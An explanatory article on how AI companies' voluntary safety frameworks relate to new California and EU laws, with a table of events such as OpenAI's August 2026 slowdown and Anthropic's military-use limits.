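| OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 | Many of its staff had just called for tools to pace AI research | The attack on Hugging Face and a senator's threat |
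| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's chief executive had just backed a slower pace | Customers' need for a model that follows instructions |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Employees of rival companies supported them | The government pushed the other way |

The August slowdown is the hardest to attribute. OpenAI announced it just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that refused to slow down, according to TechSpot. But the company had also just learned that its models could break into other organisations, which would have been a reason to slow down even if nobody had demanded it. OpenAI has since promised to build voluntary standards with other laboratories, "with or without government support". It also said it would argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

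Williams and Freund note that the voluntary frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies' promises to follow these frameworks once depended on their reputations. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation.

The law makes some of the firmer promises weaker evidence of a norm. Anthropic's new risk reports contain much the same information that California and the European Union expect, so the company might have had to produce most of it anyway. The law also lets companies decide much of what their frameworks say, which gives them a reason to promise less.

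OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Its older framework still covers its wider approach to risk, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. The separation may encourage the companies to set more ambitious voluntary targets, because they risk less by missing them, but it may also make those targets easier to abandon.
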